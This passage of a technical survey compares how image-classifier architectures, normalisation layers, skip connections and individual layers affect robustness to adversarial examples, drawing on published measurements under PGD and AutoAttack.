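ResNet38's accuracy under PGD rose from 20.8% to 72.3% without adversarial training. A gain this large needs testing with a stronger attack, particularly since accuracy under the Carlini–Wagner attack was only 29.2%, but Awais and colleagues report no results under AutoAttack. Unlike BN, this layer doesn't cancel changes of scale. Making its input ten times as large makes its output $10^{0.8} \approx 6.3$ times as large, so activations may grow from layer to layer. Very large output scores made gradients vanish in the defence by Atzmon and colleagues, and the same could have happened here.

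A more direct approach is to limit how much a BN layer can stretch a perturbation. With stored averages, the layer stretches it by at most the largest absolute value of the fixed scale $a$ across the channels, so reducing $\gamma$ during training can cap the stretch. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) proposes this for networks whose convolutional layers already have a similar cap, because uncapped BN layers can undo the benefit of capping the convolutional layers. In the same work, removing BN altogether made the networks more robust but noticeably less accurate on clean images.

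*On the Importance of Gaussianizing Representations* (2025) describes a variant of BN that also pushes the distribution of each unit's activations towards a Gaussian. In a network trained with this variant, later layers amplified random noise added at one hidden layer less than they did in a BN network. This is one of the few comparisons of normalisation methods that perturb hidden layers directly, but it uses random noise rather than PGD.

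Whether BN itself makes networks more vulnerable to ordinary attacks remains partly open. For ordinarily trained convolutional networks, most comparisons at small attack budgets show that it does, and that other normalisation layers have similar effects. In adversarial training, whether BN increases or reduces vulnerability depends on the training images and the rest of the design. Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues proved in *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization* (November 2026) that sensitivity to the input can grow exponentially with depth in the worst case, but random pairs of nearby inputs showed no such growth in their experiments. Many language models use root-mean-square normalisation, a version of LN that does not subtract the mean, but none of these comparisons includes it. The LN results come from convolutional networks, so they are weak evidence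 about transformers.

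## Comparing convolutional networks, residual networks and transformers

Comparisons between whole architectures, like most comparisons of networks with and without BN, nearly always attack the input, so they don't show which layers are weak. There is much less evidence about hidden layers. The split networks that Zhang and colleagues attacked were all convolutional, the direct attacks on language models have no equivalent for convolutional networks, and the label-free attack disturbed the hidden layers of EfficientNets and vision transformers only through the image. None of the comparisons below perturbs hidden layers directly, though one measures how far an input attack moves the output of each block in a WideResNet.

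### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

Early studies of vision transformers reported that they resist attacks better than convolutional networks. In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) objected that these studies had compared a ResNet-50 with about 25 million weights to a transformer with 86 million, and had trained the two differently. They instead compared ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a transformer with about 22 million weights. After ordinary training on ImageNet, both models had about 77% accuracy on clean images. Under AutoAttack with a perturbation budget of 0.001 (about 0.25/255), DeiT-S kept 22.1% accuracy and ResNet-50 kept 17.8%. At 4/255, the usual budget for ImageNet, both fell to zero.

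Bai's team then trained both networks adversarially and attacked them at 4/255:

| Network | Activation function | Clean | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ReLU | 66.8% | 32.3% | 26.4% |
| ResNet-50 | GELU | 67.4% | 40.3% | 35.5% |
| DeiT-S | GELU | 66.5% | 40.3% | 35.5% |

Transformers normally use GELU, a smooth function shaped much like ReLU. Replacing ReLU with GELU in ResNet-50 closed a nine-point gap. Bai and colleagues attribute the gap to ReLU's kink at zero, which they say weakens adversarial training.

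The two networks were still trained with different optimisers and different data augmentation (random alterations of the training images). When Bai's team trained DeiT-S with ResNet-50's recipe, its accuracy under 100-step PGD was only 31.9%, eight points lower than that of the ResNet-50 with GELU. ResNet-50's training collapsed with the transformer's optimiser. The tie in the table is therefore between networks that were each trained with a recipe that suited them.

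Augmentation mattered even more against visible patches covering up to a tenth of the image. An ordinarily trained ResNet-50 kept 19.7% accuracy, compared with 47.7% for DeiT-S. Training ResNet-50 with two of DeiT-S's augmentations raised its accuracy to 52.4%.

*RobustART* (2021) found that, with aligned training settings, transformers resisted adversarial noise better than convolutional networks but natural noise worse. Bai and colleagues, in the same year, found no difference in adversarial robustness and an advantage for transformers on natural changes to images. Augmentation may explain part of the conflict. According to *RobustART*, it usually lowers adversarial robustness and improves natural robustness, and in Bai's default set-up only the transformer was trained with it. But Bai's team attributes the transformer's advantage on natural changes mainly to its architecture.

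Later work suggested that the training method matters even more. In *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (2022), a modified training method raised the AutoAttack accuracy of ViT-B at 4/255 from 28.8% to 34.6%. It raised the accuracy of Swin-B, a transformer that computes attention within small windows, only from 37.9% to 38.6%.

Small changes to the first layers can also affect the robustness of the whole network. Many vision transformers begin by cutting the image into separate square patches. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) replaced this step with a few overlapping convolutions, both in ViTs and in ConvNeXts, which are convolutional networks that borrow several features from transformers. Of the minor changes they tried, this one had the most notable effect on robustness.

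### The strongest current models

*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) compared four strong ImageNet classifiers, all trained on three-step PGD attacks at 4/255, and measured their accuracy on the same 1,000 images.

| Network | Type | Weights | Normalisation and activation | Clean | AutoAttack, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
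| ResNet-101 | Convolutional | 45 million | BN, ReLU | 71.0% | 42.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | Transformer | 87 million | LN, GELU | 74.7% | 49.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L | Convolutional | 198 million | LN, GELU | 78.8% | 60.1% |
| Swin-L | Transformer | 197 million | LN, GELU | 79.7% | 62.3% |

The two convolutional networks, ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L, are 18 points apart, while ConvNeXt-L and the transformer Swin-L are only 2.2 points apart, or 22 images. ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L are nearly the same size and were both trained for 300 epochs with similar methods. ResNet-101 is much smaller and was trained on a shorter schedule with a different optimiser. When size and training are similar, we can therefore infer little about a network's robustness from whether it is convolutional.

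Public rankings favour different architectures on different datasets. When Bunzel (2026) surveyed RobustBench in July 2026 for *VanillaBench*, a modified Swin-L led on ImageNet, with 62.12% accuracy under AutoAttack at a perturbation limit of 4/255, while WideResNets led on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The newest model in the rankings dated from 2024, so they may miss recent progress.

The ImageNet leader's figure may also be a little high. The model uses MeanSparse, an operation that filters a trained network's hidden features. On CIFAR-10, adding MeanSparse to the best WideResNet raised its AutoAttack accuracy at 8/255 by 1.6 points, to 75.28%. But RobustBench also lists a stronger attack, adapted to MeanSparse, that lowers the modified network's accuracy to 73.10%, slightly below the original network's.

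### Depth, width and the last stage

Mądry and colleagues found that larger networks gained more from adversarial training, and that small ones trained against PGD sometimes learned nothing useful. Researchers later tested where in the network to add the extra capacity.

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks*, started from WideResNet-34-10, which has three stages of five residual blocks. They varied the number of blocks in each stage independently (1, 3, 5, 7 or 9), trained all 125 resulting networks adversarially on CIFAR-10 and attacked them with 20-step PGD at 8/255. Some networks with 20 million weights were more robust than others with over 80 million. The five most robust had only one or three blocks in the last stage. The most robust had 9, 7 and 1 blocks and about half the weights of WideResNet-34-10,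 which ranked 45th.

Narrowing the last stage worked about as well. Cutting its width to 40% raised accuracy under PGD from about 52% to about 54%. Removing the stage lowered accuracy by two points, so the network needs some capacity there. Making either of the first two stages shallower reduced robustness.

The team then compared two WideResNets with about 67 million weights each, one of uniform width and one with wider early stages and a narrower last stage. The table gives their accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255 for four versions of adversarial training.

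| Training method | Uniform width | Narrow last stage |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 49.2% | 50.0% |
| TRADES | 51.8% | 53.5% |
| MART | 51.2% | 52.5% |
| With 500,000 extra images | 61.0% | 61.6% |

The gains are consistent but small. On ImageNet, the same change to ResNet-50 raised accuracy under ten-step PGD from 30.5% to 31.1%.

The networks also differ in computation, even though they have equal numbers of weights. Early stages work on larger grids, so widening them takes a lot of computation, and the network with the narrow last stage needs about twice as many operations per image. Some of its advantage could come from this extra computation.

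Moving blocks between stages is a cleaner test. Each new stage halves the height and width of the grid and doubles the number of channels, so a block needs about the same amount of computation in any stage if the widening factor is the same. In *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2022) trained networks with 343 combinations of stage depths. Among networks with the same total number of blocks, those with fewer blocks in the last stage were the most robust, and those with more blocks there were the least robust. A further 512 combinations of stage widths gave a similar pattern. The team recommends depths in the ratio 2:2:1 and, for a fixed amount of computation, deep and narrow networks over shallow and wide ones.

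They also redesigned the residual block. Their smallest network combined both changes and kept 54.4% accuracy under AutoAttack with 19 million weights, compared with 52.8% for a standard WideResNet with 267 million. For networks with four stages, *RobArch* (2023) recommends 5, 8, 13 and 1 blocks. Several searches have therefore arrived at a small last stage, though all of them used adversarial training.

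Does this make the last stage the most vulnerable part? Hanxun Huang and colleagues, who ran the 2021 search, provide the only measurements inside the network. For the output of each block they computed

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{x}\max_{x'}\frac{\|h_i(x')-h_i(x)\|_1}{\|x'-x\|_\infty},$$

where $n$ is the number of images and PGD supplies the altered image $x'$. The ratio shows how strongly the front part amplifies an input attack. It rose from block to block within each stage and dropped at the start of the next.

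The drops are hard to interpret because the $\ell_1$ norm adds up the changes in all of a stage's output values, and each new stage has half as many. The ratio would therefore fall even if a typical value changed as much as before. Comparing the ten class scores avoids this problem. The network with a narrow last stage amplified the attack more than the uniform network did in the first two stages, but less in the class scores. Narrowing the first stage reduced the ratio in that stage but not at the output.

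These results suggest that the last stage largely determines whether a disturbance from earlier layers reaches the output. They don't show how large a direct perturbation at each layer must be to change the answer. A large last stage may simply give an adversarially trained network more capacity than it can use robustly.

### Skip connections

The path that carries the input around a residual block's own computation, $F_l$, is a skip connection. Let $J_l$ be the matrix of derivatives of $F_l$. For three blocks, the gradient that an attacker follows is

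$$\nabla_{x_0}L = (I+J_0)^\top(I+J_1)^\top(I+J_2)^\top\,\nabla_{x_3}L,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. Multiplying this out gives eight terms, one for each route through or around the blocks. One of them goes around all three, so part of the gradient reaches the start unaltered.

Suppose each $x_l$ is a single number and every block has a derivative of 0.1. Over ten blocks, the gradient shrinks to $0.1^{10}$, or one ten-billionth, of its original size without skip connections, but grows to $1.1^{10} \approx 2.6$ times its original size with them. The same factors scale a small perturbation as it moves forward through the network, so skip connections both help an attacker find a perturbation and keep it from shrinking.

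Wu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Skip Connections Matter*, tested what happens when an attack favours the skip path. Their Skip Gradient Method multiplies each $J_l$ by a number $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 when computing the gradient, but leaves the network itself alone. With $\gamma = 0.5$, a route through three blocks counts for an eighth of its usual weight. The team made adversarial images on several source networks and tried them on Inception-v3, with a budget of 16/255:

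| Source network | Success with PGD | Success when favouring the skip path |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 23.2% | 28.9% |
| ResNet-34 | 24.4% | 43.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.8% | 36.7% |
| ResNet-152 | 26.6% | 44.8% |
| DenseNet-121 | 30.7% | 57.4% |
| DenseNet-201 | 36.0% | 65.5% |

The method helped with every source, and most with DenseNets, in which each layer receives the outputs of many earlier ones. Wu and colleagues call this a security weakness of skip connections. But the target, Inception-v3, has no skip connections, so the experiment shows that networks with them are useful for preparing attacks, not that they are easy to fool. Shihua Huang and colleagues, who ran the 2022 search, even treat it as well established that residual connections make networks more robust.

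The advantage also isn't specific to skip connections. *On the Adversarial Transferability of Generalized "Skip Connections"* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to vision transformers, which have one skip connection around the attention step and another around the small network that follows it. It also applied the method to Inception networks, where the parallel paths merely differ in length, and transfer improved in almost all cases. However, relying on skip connections alone weakens the attack because the gradient then contains too little information about the input. The method plausibly improves transfer because long routes through many blocks carry more of the source network's peculiarities, as the late layers seem to do in the Intermediate Level Attack.

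### What changes along with the architecture

ResNet-101 and Swin-L differ in size, normalisation, activation function, first layer, optimiser and length of training, as well as in whether they use attention. Researchers therefore can't attribute the 20-point gap to any one of these differences. They also can't always add up the effects of separate changes, because some depend on each other.

The apparent effect of an activation function can depend on both the normalisation and the training recipe. Bai and colleagues gained nine points by replacing ReLU with GELU. But when Shihua Huang and colleagues tuned weight decay separately for each activation function, ReLU did at least as well as the smooth functions in most of their basic tests. One smooth function, SiLU, had an advantage only with longer and more elaborate adversarial training. Smooth functions also worked well only if weight decay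 was not applied to batch normalisation's learned scale and shift.

The choice of attack can also favour one architecture. *Adventures of Trustworthy Vision-Language Models* (2023) points out that most comparisons use attacks developed for convolutional networks. *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) reports that transformers lose more accuracy than ResNets when an attacker alters the phase of an image's frequencies, which shifts where patterns appear in the image. A ranking based on PGD or AutoAttack may not hold for phase attacks.

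Some comparisons don't use attacks. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) rates networks by the image frequencies they rely on. Transformers score better than convolutional networks on this measure, and the number of weights doesn't correlate with robustness. These scores may be evidence about the features that transformers learn, but they don't replace testing under attack. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) notes that the comparative studies it reviews measure performance without analysing what attention contributes.

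Differences in layer size would also complicate a direct comparison of hidden layers. For a standard ImageNet image, the output of ResNet-50 shrinks from 802,816 numbers after the first stage to 100,352 after the last, while every layer of ViT-B/16 outputs 151,296. Attacks with a fixed perturbation budget tend to do more damage in larger layers, so the two networks could show different patterns of vulnerability across depth even if they were trained identically.

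## Tracing an input attack through the layers and retraining them

Researchers can find the layers where an ordinary input attack takes effect without choosing a perturbation budget for each layer. They can attack an image and compare each layer's activations with those for the clean image. They can also retrain some layers on attacked images while keeping the rest frozen, to see which layers have to change before the attack stops working.

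### How far the activations move

Khalooei, Homayounpour and Amirmazlaghani (2022), in *Layer-wise Regularized Adversarial Training using Layers Sustainability Analysis framework*, attack the image, giving $x'$, and compute the relative error at each layer $i$:

$$\frac{\|h_i(x') - h_i(x)\|_2}{\|h_i(x)\|_2}.$$

This is the same kind of ratio as the Layer Vulnerability Score for network traffic classifiers. The method, Layer Sustainability Analysis, flags a layer as vulnerable if its ratio exceeds the average over all layers by more than $\eta$ standard deviations. The number of flagged layers therefore depends partly on the experimenter's choice of $\eta$.

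The flagged layers differed between the four networks tested. Counting from 0, the method picked layer 2, the last hidden layer, in a small fully connected network for points in a plane, and layer 1 in a WideResNet for CIFAR-10. The paper is inconsistent about the other two networks. It gives layer 2 and later layer 0 for a small convolutional network on MNIST, and layer 0 and later layer 1 for VGG-19 on CIFAR-10. In the two deep networks, WideResNet and VGG-19, the largest relative change came very early.

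Because the ratio divides by the clean size, rescaling all the activations does not change it, but adding a constant to them does. Suppose two units have clean values of 10 and 11, and an attack moves both to 10.5. The relative error is about 5%. If the next layer subtracts 10.5 from each unit, the clean values become $-0.5$ and $0.5$, the attacked values become 0 and 0, and the relative error rises to 100%, even though the two layers carry the same information. BN makes this kind of subtraction, so a layer can look safe or vulnerable depending on whether the error is measured before or after BN.

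Khalooei and colleagues also tested whether a flagged layer is a good one to harden. During adversarial training, they added a penalty on the relative error at a chosen layer. In the fully connected network, penalising the flagged layer gave the best overall accuracy of the three hidden layers with each of four training methods. With TRADES, a common variant of adversarial training, accuracy under FGSM at a budget of 0.3 was 74.2% without the penalty. Penalising the first hidden layer raised it to 76.4%, the second to 77.0%, and the flagged third layer to 81.3%.

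This is encouraging, but the flagged layer feeds the output directly, so a penalty there limits the change in the output whatever the earlier layers do. That penalty might have worked best even if the largest relative error had been in another layer. On CIFAR-10, penalising layer 1 raised accuracy under FGSM by 0.6 to 4.6 points in VGG-19 and by 1.1 to 3.1 points in the WideResNet, depending on the allowed perturbation size, but the team reports no comparison with other layers. One-step FGSM is also a weak test of a defence.

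Other measures apply to single features within a layer. Madaan, Shin and Hwang (2020), in *Adversarial Neural Pruning with Latent Vulnerability Suppression*, define a feature's vulnerability as the average absolute change that an input attack causes in it, and remove the features that change most. Their measure doesn't divide by the feature's size on clean inputs, so just shrinking the network's activations could lower it.

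A feature can change a lot under attack without causing the wrong answer. To test which changes matter, Coppola and Lee (2024), in *Investigating and Unmasking Feature-Level Vulnerabilities of CNNs to Adversarial Perturbations*, ran clean images through the network but replaced a few first-layer channels with their values from the attacked images. In a ResNet-20 for CIFAR-10, replacing three particular channels out of 16 cut accuracy by 98 points, while most of the other 559 possible sets of three had little effect. The same channels mattered most under two other kinds of attack, and channels with larger weights tended to be more vulnerable. The experiment covers only the first layer, so it doesn't show which layers are most vulnerable, but it does show that averaging over a whole layer can hide which channels cause the damage.

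### Turning activations back into images

In *Understanding and Diagnosing Vulnerability under Adversarial Attacks*, Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2020) measured whether a layer's activations lead to the wrong class, rather than how far an attack moves them. For each layer, they trained a generator, a network that turns the layer's activations into a new image. They trained it to produce images that look like real data and that the classifier gives the same label as the original. Features that don't affect the label tend to disappear from these images. In a classifier that guesses gender from photographs of faces, for example, a hat turned into hair over successive layers.

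They then attacked the input, generated an image from each layer and gave that image back to the classifier. If $\text{Acc}_i$ is the share of images from layer $i$ that it labels correctly, the vulnerability of the layer is the drop in accuracy since the previous one:

$$\text{Vul}_1 = 1 - \text{Acc}_1, \qquad \text{Vul}_i = \text{Acc}_{i-1} - \text{Acc}_i.$$

The drops add up to $1 - \text{Acc}_L$, where $L$ is the last layer, so the measure divides the attack's total damage among the layers. The table shows the results for an MNIST classifier under PGD with a budget of 0.3.

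| Layer | Ordinary training: accuracy | Drop | Adversarial training: accuracy | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 52.6% | 47.4 | 95.1% | 4.9 |
| Convolution 2, max pooling | 26.3% | 26.3 | 94.0% | 1.1 |
| Convolution 3 | 21.6% | 4.7 | 93.9% | 0.1 |
| Convolution 4, max pooling | 9.9% | 11.7 | 92.6% | 1.3 |
| Fully connected 1 | 4.3% | 5.6 | 90.1% | 2.5 |
| Fully connected 2 | 3.0% | 1.3 | 90.0% | 0.1 |
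| Fully connected 3 | 3.5% | −0.5 | 89.5% | 0.5 |

In the ordinary network, almost three-quarters of the images were already lost after two layers. The figure for the first layer may be too high because it starts from 100% and so includes every image that the generator would have rendered badly even without an attack. The table has no matching figures for clean images. The small drop in the adversarially trained network suggests that this error is minor, although that network has its own generators.

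Two of the four layers that Zheng and colleagues identify as vulnerable contain max pooling, which divides each channel into squares of four values and keeps only the largest. The attack changed which value was the largest in 40.9% of the squares at the first pooling layer and 18.1% at the second. The researchers therefore tried average pooling, which outputs the mean of the four values, in adversarially trained networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10.

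| Network | PGD, 100 steps: max pooling | PGD, 100 steps: average pooling |
|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network, MNIST | 82.0% | 87.5% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 45.7% | 47.1% |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 51.7% | 52.6% |

Average pooling also did better under the three other attacks tried on each network, though it never gained more than 2.3 points on CIFAR-10. This consistency is good evidence that average pooling is the safer choice in these networks, and a test with AutoAttack would make that evidence stronger.

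The team's explanation is that max pooling loses more information. Yet average pooling also replaces four numbers with one. A simpler reason may be that it damps uneven disturbances. If an attack raises one of four values by 0.8 and leaves the others alone, the maximum can rise by 0.8, but the mean rises by only 0.2. In general, a perturbation of the four values with an $\ell_2$ length of $\epsilon$ can move the maximum by $\epsilon$ and the mean by at most

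$$\frac{1}{4}\sum_{j=1}^{4}\delta_j \le \frac{1}{4}\sqrt{4}\,\epsilon = \frac{\epsilon}{2}.$$

This advantage disappears under an $\ell_\infty$ limit on the four values, because an attacker who raises all of them by $\epsilon$ raises both the maximum and the mean by $\epsilon$.

### Layers from which the right class is still readable

A 2024 workshop paper, *Standard adversarial attacks only fool the final layer*, seems to contradict the finding that an attack does most of its damage early. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) describe what appears to be the same experiment at greater length in *Ensemble everything everywhere*. They fine-tuned a ResNet-152 on CIFAR-10, froze it, and trained a linear probe (a single layer of weights that predicts the class) on the activations of each layer.

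They then attacked the network's own output with a budget of 8/255 and checked what the probes predicted. The probes on early and intermediate layers still mostly predicted the original class and were only slightly less accurate than on clean images. The probability of the attacker's target class rose only in the very last layers. An earlier paper, *FDA* (2019), had found something similar, in that images reconstructed from the deep features of photographs attacked with standard PGD looked much like those reconstructed from the clean photographs.

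Fort and Lakshminarayanan also attacked individual probes by changing the image. The attacked probe's accuracy fell to zero, whichever layer it read, but the effect was mostly limited to nearby layers. The layers fell roughly into early, middle and late groups, and an attack on one group usually had little effect on the predictions from the others.

Early layers are therefore not inherently robust. An attacker who targets a probe on an early layer can corrupt its predictions with the usual pixel budget. Attacks on the network's output leave those predictions mostly intact because the attacker has no reason to change them.

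The two researchers hoped to use this as a defence, reasoning that if different layers are hard to fool together, a vote among their probes should be hard to fool too. They combined such votes with a network that takes in several blurred and noisy copies of the image, and reported about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack, without adversarial training. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) found that the randomness and the voting had hidden the gradient from the attacker. Attacks adapted to the defence lowered accuracy from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100. The observation about separate layers may still be correct, but an attacker can still fool enough of them with one image to change the vote.

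### Readable but abnormal activations

Another experiment found large changes from the start of the network. Siddiqui and Breuel (2021), in *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks*, compared clean and attacked activations after each of the four groups of blocks in a ResNet-50. They took the vectors of channel values at random positions in 1,000 images and plotted them in two dimensions with t-SNE, a method that tries to keep similar vectors close together. The clean and attacked vectors had visibly different distributions after the first group and hardly overlapped after the fourth. In adversarially trained networks, the two distributions nearly matched at every depth.

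t-SNE plots can exaggerate the gap between two sets of points because the method doesn't preserve distances. But two other ways of reducing the dimensions gave the same result on both ImageNet and CIFAR-10.

How can the attacked activations be abnormal after the first group of blocks if a probe can still read the right class there? Suppose a layer has two units, $a$ and $b$, and that for a typical clean image $a = 1$ and $b$ is close to 0. The rest of the network computes the score $a + 10b$ and is right if the score is positive. Now an attack leaves $a$ alone and moves $b$ to $-0.2$:

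- A probe that relies on $a$ still gives the right class.
- The score is $1 - 2 = -1$, so the network's answer is wrong.
- The value $b = -0.2$ hardly ever occurs in clean images, so the attacked activations stand out.
- The relative error is 20%, which reveals that something moved but not whether it matters.

All the experiments could therefore be right about the same layer. The first layers of an attacked network must contain the cause of the error, because $f(x') = g_i(h_i(x'))$ and the back part, $g_i$, receives nothing from the image except $h_i(x')$. When the final answer is wrong, $h_i(x')$ leads $g_i$ to the wrong class at every layer $i$, even if another classifier could still extract the right class from it.

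This also helps explain why Zheng's generators gave such different results from the probes. Their training rewards them for keeping whatever the classifier uses, so in the example a generator would have to account for $b$, whereas a probe only has to predict the class of clean images and may ignore $b$. The networks, datasets and budgets also differ, and the budget of 0.3 on MNIST is about ten times 8/255.

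Sabour's attack with a guide image showed that an attacked image can produce normal activations. Siddiqui and Breuel suspect that the attacks that still succeed against adversarially trained networks work similarly, by turning one normal set of features into another. If so, detectors that look for unusual activations would fail on the networks that are hardest to attack.

### Retraining early or late layers

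In their main experiment, Siddiqui and Breuel retrained parts of a network to find where its vulnerability lies. They divided VGG and ResNet classifiers into six modules and trained each whole network either normally or adversarially. They then reset some modules to random weights, retrained those modules with the other kind of training while the rest stayed frozen, and attacked the resulting network with 200 steps of PGD.

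On CIFAR-10, they found that a network was robust only if its early layers were last trained on attacked images. Retraining the late modules of an ordinary network on attacked images did not make it robust. Retraining just the first two modules of an adversarially trained network on clean images removed its robustness but barely changed its clean accuracy. The pattern held for every combination of modules in ResNet-18, so adding a late module to the retrained set did not make up for leaving out the first ones.

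Siddiqui and Breuel also moved the boundary one layer at a time in ResNet-18. Retraining the first layer on attacked images brought the largest single gain, and the gains flattened after the first seven layers. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet with larger images than CIFAR-10, later modules mattered more. On the full ImageNet, where they tested only ResNet-50, the middle modules also contributed a lot. They suggest that recognising a larger object requires layers that take in more of the image, and that the first modules have too few weights to provide robustness on their own.

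Siddiqui and Breuel conclude that retraining only the early layers is "both necessary and sufficient" for robustness. That claim is too strong even for their own ImageNet results. The CIFAR-10 results also need a caveat, because the networks contain BN and were retrained on equal numbers of clean and attacked images. With that mixture, PGD can greatly overstate robustness, as it did for Zhang's ResNet18 with shared BN. Siddiqui and Breuel argue that only the relative figures matter, which is reasonable if PGD overstates the robustness of all their networks equally, but nobody has checked that.

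*Early Layers Are More Important For Adversarial Robustness* (Bakiskan, Cekic and Madhow, 2022) reports a similar experiment on CIFAR-10, with the accuracy for every possible boundary. The table shows accuracy under 100 steps of PGD at 8/255 for their ResNet, which has one convolution followed by four groups of blocks. The whole network had 48.4% accuracy under attack after adversarial training and 0.0% after ordinary training. "Frozen" marks the part that they first trained within a complete network and then kept fixed.

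| Early part ends after | Early ordinary (frozen), late adversarial | Early ordinary, late adversarial (frozen) | Early adversarial (frozen), late ordinary | Early adversarial, late ordinary (frozen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 47.1% | 13.9% | 0.0% | 9.3% |
| First group | 43.1% | 0.2% | 1.4% | 13.6% |
| Second group | 17.5% | 0.0% | 12.5% | 29.8% |
| Third group | Training failed | 0.1% | 29.3% | 45.8% |
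| Fourth group | Training failed | 0.0% | 45.1% | 49.1% |

The first two columns of figures both describe networks with ordinary early layers and adversarially trained late ones. With an ordinary first group, accuracy under attack was 43.1% if the late layers had learned to work with it and 0.2% if they had not. Adversarial training of the first group is not necessary for robustness in this network, because the later layers can make up for most of what it lacks. They can compensate less when more ordinary groups are frozen. Accuracy fell to 17.5% with two frozen, and with slightly more the late layers could not learn at all. Bakiskan and colleagues attribute this to disturbances that have grown too large by the time they reach those layers.

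Retraining the early layers wasn't sufficient either. Adversarially retraining the layers up to the middle of the second group, about as deep as Siddiqui and Breuel's seven layers, gave 26.7% accuracy under attack, only a little more than half of what the network could reach. It is not clear why the two experiments disagree. Siddiqui and Breuel used one ResNet design, suited to large photographs, for all their datasets. It shrinks the image to a quarter of its height and width before the first block, so on small CIFAR-10 images the later layers may have had too little detail left to compensate.

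The title of Bakiskan's paper needs some explanation, given this table. The team prefers loss under attack to accuracy as a measure because accuracy stays close to zero until much of the network has had adversarial training. In the third column of figures, using adversarially trained layers for the whole first group, instead of none, cut the loss from 38.1 to 19.8, about half of the possible reduction. Accuracy rose by only 1.4 points, about 3% of the possible gain. The early layers made the network much less confident in its wrong answers, but nearly all its answers were still wrong.

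The stronger evidence for the importance of early layers comes from retraining one layer at a time on clean images in an otherwise adversarially trained ResNet. Retraining the first convolution reduced accuracy under attack from 48.4% to 14.1%, while retraining the last reduced it only to 39.2%. The effect shrank gradually but unevenly from early to late layers. In VGG, retraining the second convolution had the largest effect, reducing accuracy under attack to 2.1%.

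Retraining a single BN layer did less harm. Accuracy fell to 34.9% when the first BN layer of the ResNet was retrained, but never below 42.9% when the retrained layer was in the last group. This is only weak evidence that deep BN layers are not the network's main weak point, because a BN layer has few weights to change, the frozen layers around it limit what it can do, and the team ran each experiment only once.

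### Why the best layer to retrain need not be the weakest

An early layer can be a good place to remove vulnerability without being the layer at which a perturbation does most damage. Consider a network with two layers, each of which multiplies a disturbance by a fixed factor. Let the factors be 4 and 10, let the attacker change the input by 0.1, and suppose that the answer changes if the output moves by more than 1. The output moves by

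$$0.1 \times 4 \times 10 = 4,$$

so the attack succeeds. If adversarial retraining reduces the first factor to 0.2, the output moves by only 0.2 and the network withstands the attack. But an attacker who perturbs the representation between the two layers directly still needs a change of just over 0.1, exactly as before. Retraining the first layer has protected the second from disturbances in the image without making it any less fragile.

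Reducing the second factor to 0.2 would also have protected the network, since the output would then move by $0.1 \times 4 \times 0.2 = 0.08$. In this simple model, retraining works on a layer that can damp the disturbance and still pass on the information needed to classify the image. The sizes of the factors before retraining don't determine which layers can do this. A layer with few weights may be unable to, and a late layer may receive a signal in which the disturbance is already too large to remove.

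How vulnerable a layer appears also depends on what the other layers do. In Bakiskan's ResNet, an ordinarily trained first convolution lowered the network's robustness by about one point when the later layers could adapt to it, and by more than 34 points when they couldn't. Neither figure therefore measures the vulnerability of that layer alone.

This helps to reconcile the retraining experiments with Kumari's finding that adversarially trained networks were more vulnerable in their hidden layers than at the input, since the same would be true of the two-layer network after retraining. It may also explain why LAT worked best when applied well inside the CIFAR-10 network: the early layers already had adversarial training, so the later layers had more room to improve.

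## Theoretical explanations and how they fare against the measurements

### Amplification

The network whose two layers multiply a disturbance by 4 and 10 is a simple case of a general inequality. Let $L_h$, $L_g$ and $L_f$ be the Lipschitz constants of the front part, the back part and the whole network. The front part stretches the distance between two images by at most $L_h$, and the back part stretches the result by at most $L_g$, so

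$$L_f \le L_g L_h.$$

The bound can be very loose, because one part may shrink the direction that the other stretches most. Suppose the front part multiplies the first of two numbers by 10 and the second by 0.1, and the back part does the opposite. Both constants are 10, so the bound is 100, but the whole network returns its input unchanged, so $L_f = 1$. If an attacker changes the hidden layer directly, the back part still stretches some of those changes tenfold.

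Amplification also affects what an absolute budget measures. For example, a chain of three layers might multiply a single number by 4, 0.5 and 2. The input is 1, and the answer changes if the output moves by 1.

| Where the attacker acts | Clean value | Gain still to come | Smallest successful change | Relative to clean value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 1 | 4 | 0.25 | 25% |
| After layer 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 25% |
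| After layer 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 25% |

In absolute terms, the input looks four times as vulnerable as the first layer's output. Relative to the size of the activations, the two are equally vulnerable, because the same gains scale both the signal and the perturbation. Setting aside biases and nonlinear units, relative thresholds can differ between layers only if the network's gain is different in the direction of the perturbation than in the direction of the signal.

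For example, let the clean input be $(1, 0)$ and let the answer again change if the output moves by 1. In network A, the first layer multiplies the second number by 10, and the second layer adds the two numbers. The gradient is $(1, 10)$ at the input and $(1, 1)$ at the hidden layer, so an $\ell_2$ attacker needs a change of 10% at the input but 71% at the hidden layer. In network B, the first layer multiplies the second number by 0.1, and the second layer multiplies it by 10 before adding. The attacker now needs a change of 71% at the input but 10% at the hidden layer. Both networks give the same output for the clean input.

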